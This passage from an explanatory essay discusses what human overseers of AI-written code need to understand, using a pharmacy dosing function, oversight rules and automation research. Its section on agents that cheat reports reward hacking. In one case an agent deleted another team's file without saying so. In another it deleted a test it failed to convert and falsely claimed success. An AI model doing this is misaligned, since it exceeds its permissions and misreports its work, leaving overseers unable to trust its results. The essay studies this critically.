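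One practitioner describes a ten-minute repair that becomes a four-hour investigation because nobody knows how the system works. Another found that people spent less time writing and more time reviewing, so features took as long as before. Others report that engineers avoid parts of the program they no longer trust, or that a few people get all the difficult work because only they know the background. People who understand less are also worse at supervising agents, and may accept even more of the agents' work without thinking. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that this could become a vicious circle, much like the one in Meng's model, but say that nobody has yet studied it properly.

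To reduce the debt, practitioners mostly recommend familiar methods. They take turns being responsible for different parts of the program, walk each other through code that agents wrote, restructure it together, and set aside time for this. Some have an AI explain the code or quiz them about it. Others try to avoid the debt by keeping changes small enough to review in one sitting, recording the reasons for them, and refusing to add code that its author can't explain. One suggests a check every three months, in which two engineers each try to explain the files that agents have changed most.

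Such a check is close to the tests of understanding that researchers use, and it would suit a team like Lopopolo's. There is less evidence for some of the other remedies. A few practitioners recommend typing out an agent's code by hand, but this made no noticeable difference in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Code review can spread understanding only if reviewers discuss reasons, and an earlier study cited by Tavantzis and colleagues found that 42 per cent of review comments contained suggestions without explanations.

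The review can't show how common cognitive debt is, and the researchers deliberately didn't count how often each complaint appears. They searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", which would tend to find people who had noticed a problem. A programmer who had forgotten how the code worked and never needed to know would have little reason to write about it. Eleven of the sources came from companies or vendors, some of which may have had something to sell. The sources are also not entirely independent. Their number peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey published a widely read post on the subject, although the researchers excluded any that merely repeated her argument. The practitioners describe many remedies, but the researchers didn't test whether any of them work.

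## What a human overseer of AI-written code has to understand

A team with a lot of cognitive debt still has to answer for its program when something goes wrong. Oversight is a person's ability to judge, correct, refuse and answer for what a machine has produced, and it doesn't require knowing everything about a program. An overseer may know that the code passes its tests, what it should do, how it works, or why its makers designed it that way, and can know one of these without the others. For example, a pharmacist may know why a rule about medicines exists but be unable to read the program that applies it.

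### Three errors in two lines

Suppose a pharmacy hands out sleeping tablets in boxes of 30, and patients take one a night. They may collect a new box once the last one should have no more than seven tablets left, which is 23 days after they collected it. An agent writes this function to decide whether a patient may have a box today:

```
def may_collect(last, today):
    return day_of_year(today) - day_of_year(last) >= 30
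```

The agent also writes two tests. A patient who comes back after 10 days should get nothing, and one who comes back after 40 days should get a box. The function passes both. An overseer who knows only that the tests passed will not notice that patients have to wait 30 days instead of 23. Someone who knows the rule could try day 25 and see that the function wrongly gives nothing.

Suppose she changes the 30 to 23 and tries a dozen dates in spring, and every answer is right. The function still breaks at New Year, because it subtracts one day number from another and the numbering restarts in January. If a patient collects a box on 20 December (day 354) and returns on 20 January (day 20), the function calculates that −334 days have passed. It will refuse him that day and every day afterwards, since no day of the year has a number 23 higher than 354. Someone who knows how the function works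 can see this without guessing which dates to try.

The agent then corrects the function to count the actual days between the two dates. It now follows the pharmacy's rule exactly, and an overseer who understands every step might approve it. But the pharmacy limits early collection because a large stock of these tablets at home is dangerous. A patient who comes every 23 days uses 23 tablets and receives 30, so by her eleventh visit she has 70 left over. Reading the code more carefully would not reveal the mistake, because it is in the rule. Someone who knows the reason for the rule could notice that the function ought to track tablets as well as days.

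### Read it, test it or prove it

In *Coding is NOT solved*, the engineer Ewerlöf (2026) writes, "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." He reasons that whoever ships a program has to work out how it will behave and repair it when the AI fails. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI, so a human has to be accountable. Ewerlöf has used AI and built products with it for four years, and does not oppose it.

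Ewerlöf lists four kinds of software that people can use without reading the code: small personal tools, prototypes that show an idea is feasible, throwaway programs whose results are easy to check, and AI used as a weapon. Failure has minor consequences in the first three. In the fourth, the attacker accepts that the AI may go wrong and directs the risk at someone else, though Ewerlöf thinks even this needs tight controls.

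For everything else, he thinks the time people spend understanding code should depend on how much failure they can tolerate. A fault matters more if many people use the program, if one failure sets off others, if nothing contains the damage, or if people are slow to notice. By this standard, the pharmacy's function deserves close attention even though it has only two lines. A mistake could harm a patient, and the spare tablets might pile up for months before anyone noticed.

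But people are often responsible for things they don't understand. A hospital director, for example, is responsible for operations she could not perform. Ewerlöf could reply that she employs surgeons who can, whereas a team that relies on agents may have nobody who understands its code. His argument is a more convincing case for having someone on the team who understands the code than for requiring everyone who approves it to understand it.

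Within three days his essay had 476 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and he describes the response as overwhelmingly positive. Those who disagree with him, such as McCarthy's team at StrongDM, have a strong case that tests can examine more of a program's behaviour than any reader could. A computer could try the pharmacy's function on every pair of dates in ten years, about 6.7 million pairs, in less than a minute, and do it again after every change. This would certainly find the New Year fault, which a tired reader might miss. But someone first has to state the rule correctly, so that the results can be checked against it, and testing more dates won't reveal that the rule itself lets patients build up a stock.

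In a third approach, people write the specification and a proof assistant checks the code against it. For this function, a person would specify in a formal language that it must answer yes exactly when at least 23 days have passed. The agent would write the code and a proof that the code meets this specification for all possible dates. The proof assistant would check the proof, so the overseer would have to read only the specification.

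Machine-checked proofs of software can work very well. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found errors in every compiler they tried. One of them, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof for most of its central parts, and there they found no wrong translations in about six years of computing time. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years. Agents can now write proofs of millions of lines, so the amount of work should matter much less.

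But a proof shows only that code meets its specification if certain assumptions hold. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. The bugs arose from false assumptions, for instance about the unproved software around the systems. Many aims, such as making a web page easy to use, are also hard to state formally. And a proof assistant would accept the pharmacy's rule just as it would a safe one.

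The three approaches therefore require different knowledge. People who read the code have to understand how it works, while people who write tests or specifications have to know precisely what it should do. Whichever approach a team takes, someone still has to know why the program has its rules.

### Agents that pass by cheating

People who rely on tests also have to deal with agents that cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.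 In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
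| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many changes. If an agent made 1,500 changes to a program, about as many as OpenAI's team directed in five months, 12 would involve cheating at a rate of 0.8 per cent, and about 60 at 4.1 per cent. These figures are uncertain, because the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and 25 scenarios may not resemble a particular team's work.

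Evidence from real work suggests that serious cases are rare. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce used a language model to search thousands of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success. They counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, or if it had serious consequences. They found severe cases in 1.8 per cent of sessions from a public collection and in 0.1 per cent of their own sessions. In one session, an agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format failed to convert one of them, deleted it, and reported that it had converted the tests.

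If a test is removed, all the remaining tests could pass. An overseer who looked only at the results would see nothing wrong. They would have to read the change to notice that the test was gone, and know what it was for to decide whether its removal mattered.

### Five thousand hours of reading

One person reading a million lines of code at 200 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, or almost three years of full-time work. In a 2009 paper, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk concluded that 200 lines an hour or fewer was an effective rate for someone reviewing code alone, and that reviewers at this speed found more than half the defects. They had analysed reviews by programmers who had taken a course in disciplined programming.

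OpenAI's team produced about a million lines of code in five months. Reading it all once, at 200 lines an hour, would have taken about 5,000 hours. That is nearly twice the 2,600 hours that the original three engineers would have worked in that time at 40 hours a week, and most of the 6,100 hours that seven would have worked. But nobody can read code attentively for eight hours a day. If the original three had each read for two hours a day, they would have covered about 130,000 lines, or 13 per cent.

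The team's later pace leaves too little time for full review. The first 1,500 changes added an average of about 670 lines each, which take more than three hours to read. By June 2026 each engineer was completing 70 changes a week. If those changes were as large as the earlier ones, each engineer would have needed about 230 hours a week to read them, more than the 168 hours a week contains. Later changes may well have been smaller, but they would have to be much smaller for an engineer to read them all in a working week and still do other work.

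A team could instead let its agents write only as much as people can read. Two hours of review a day at 200 lines an hour comes to 400 lines, or nearly 90,000 in a working year. That is more than most programmers write by hand, so a team that followed Ewerlöf's advice strictly could still be faster than it was without agents, though much slower than OpenAI's.

Teams that want more speed have to decide which code to leave unread. Ewerlöf's questions about risk can help them choose. At the pharmacy, someone should read the function that controls the tablets, and probably nobody needs to read the code that displays the opening hours. But the team can't choose sensibly unless it knows what each part is for and what depends on it.

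### Why reviewers overrate their understanding

People can read every line of code and still not understand it. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programming by hand has a built-in check, because a programmer who changes unfamiliar code without understanding it will usually fail. When an agent's change already passes its tests, the reviewer has no such check and has to judge for themselves whether they understand it.

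People tend to be bad at judging how well they understand something, such as how a bicycle works. In research that Spinellis cites, they overrated their grasp of explanations more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories, and reviewers mainly need explanations. He also thinks that beginners are more at risk of accepting faulty code, because they lack the skills they would need to notice the gaps in their ability.

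The faults themselves may be harder to see. People make mistakes for many reasons, and a colleague who thinks differently can often spot them. A language model generates what is likely to come next, so its code, according to Spinellis, looks plausible even when it is wrong. In the pharmacy's function, for example, `day_of_year(today) - day_of_year(last)` looks like the number of days between two dates, but it is correct only when both dates are in the same year.

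Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check them too little. People accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems that the system has failed to deal with. The second kind of error is particularly hard to catch by reading, because there is no faulty line to look at. The pharmacy's function, for example, lacks a check on spare tablets, and nothing in the code marks where it should be.

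Spinellis bases this on psychology and on studies of other kinds of automation, and he doesn't measure how well people review an agent's code. The programmers in Oertel and colleagues' experiment found 80 per cent of the errors in code they had prompted a model to write, so review can catch most errors, at least for a single method. But the researchers had planted those errors, and a model's own mistakes might be harder to spot. Teams can also restore the missing check, as Litt does by refusing to share a change until he has passed a quiz on it.

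### What happens to people who only watch

Most experienced reviewers learned to find faults by writing and repairing code themselves. If they stop doing that, they may become worse at reviewing. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories, where engineers were automating processes and leaving operators to watch the controls and take over in an emergency.

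Experienced operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only been monitoring may become inexperienced again. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process fades too, and she thought that without practice they would not understand or remember much of what they were taught in a classroom. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

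Watching is also difficult. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge mentions one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the controls to manual.

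Programmers are usually in a better position than these operators. Code stays the same while someone reads it, and a team looking for a fault can often go back to an earlier version or ask another agent for help. Programmers are most like the operators when a service that people depend on has failed, the team can't go back to an earlier version, and the agents can't find the cause. Someone then has to quickly repair code they have never worked on.

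Better technology does not necessarily solve the problem. *The ironies of automation: still going strong at 30?*, a review published three decades after Bainbridge's paper, found that computers had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful systems would need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get so little practice on the job. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Programmers could similarly write some of the code themselves, or look for planted faults without an agent's help.

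### Doctors who got used to a second pair of eyes

A medical study tested whether experienced people do worse on their own after working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' work without AI before and after its introduction.

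In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4 per cent. A drop of six percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0089), although the true figure could plausibly lie between 1.6 and 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they had 27.6 years' experience on average.

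But this was an observational study, and something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment missed. A comparison with similar centres without AI would have helped to rule this out, but the study included none. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would happen if their first three months had been unusually good by chance.

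After AI was introduced, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 patients, more than without it in the same months but no more than before it was introduced. The researchers suggest that earlier trials may have overstated how much AI helps, because the doctors in them may have been doing worse than usual when it was off.

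Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A few months of partial help seems too little time to undo decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without the system. Such a change in attention might recover much faster than a lost skill would. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said these were the first real-world data that "might potentially indicate" deskilling in such examinations.

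The study therefore gives Bainbridge's argument only a little support. It also tested people who had learned to do the work before the AI arrived, whereas Bainbridge was more concerned about those who come later and never get the chance to learn it.

### Rules that ask for a human who understands

Some rules already require a human overseer. LLVM, an open-source project that makes widely used compiler tools, adopted one after a rise in poor contributions during 2025. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that people had used language models to submit more and more work that was not worth the time it took to review. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has similar guidelines. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight, but it is a law and applies to something different.

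| Rule | When it applies | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM's policy | When someone contributes code or text that a language model helped to produce | Read and review all of it before asking others to, answer for it as its author, and be able to answer questions about it |
| Linux kernel guidelines | When someone submits a change that tools helped to write, apart from minor aids such as spelling correction | Review it, understand it well enough to defend it, and take full responsibility |
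| Article 14 of the AI Act | While a high-risk AI system is in use | Understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, and be able to overrule or stop it |

The two software projects come close to Ewerlöf's position. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small contributions that they can fully understand. Contributors also have to name the AI tool they used, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*. Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors should also name the tool, and an AI agent can't sign off a change because only a human can certify that they have the right to submit it.

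Requiring contributors to be able to answer questions about their code is a sensible way to check whether they understand it. A reviewer might ask why a new feature belongs in one part of the compiler and not another, a question group B in Naur's story could not have answered. However, contributors who don't know can ask an agent and pass on its reply, and reviewers may not notice. The rule works best when the reviewer talks with the contributor or already knows them.

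Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain products. It applies to these systems whether people or agents wrote their code. It does not cover the pharmacy's function, which an AI wrote but which only compares two dates and so is not an AI system.

The article requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's relevant capacities and limits and stay aware of automation bias, as the circumstances require. They don't have to know how the code works. This is reasonable for someone who screens job applications, since knowing that the system underrates people with career breaks would be more useful than being able to read its code. But whoever has to repair the system will need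 to know more. Under the Act, these requirements were originally due to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

### When nobody looked

A company that writes ordinary software for sale is not bound by the rules of either open-source project, and Article 14 usually won't apply, so the company can sell code that nobody has read. In its comment on StrongDM, Stanford Law School objects that the law has always rested on the assumption that somebody looked at the work. If a security program fails because of an error that no human saw, the blame might fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the AI, or the company that sold the program.

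The comment raises two further problems. First, a customer may be told truthfully that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it, yet have no way to judge whether this is good enough. No industry standard sets how high a satisfaction score should be. Second, contracts still disclaim liability in the same words that companies used when people wrote and reviewed every line. A confident company could instead offer a guarantee based on how well its software does in tests, but insurers have no category for such a product.

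However, the law can decide who pays without anyone having understood the code. Under a directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker can owe compensation to a person injured by a defect even if nobody was careless. This narrows the gap that Stanford Law School describes, at least for some kinds of harm, and gives companies a reason to check what they sell.

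But paying for the harm doesn't repair the program, and the greater worry in the comment is that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. That may be too pessimistic about faults like the one at New Year, which an agent could probably find and correct in seconds. The agent might also guess why the pharmacy limits early collection and point out the 70 spare tablets, but somebody at the pharmacy would still have to know whether the guess was right.
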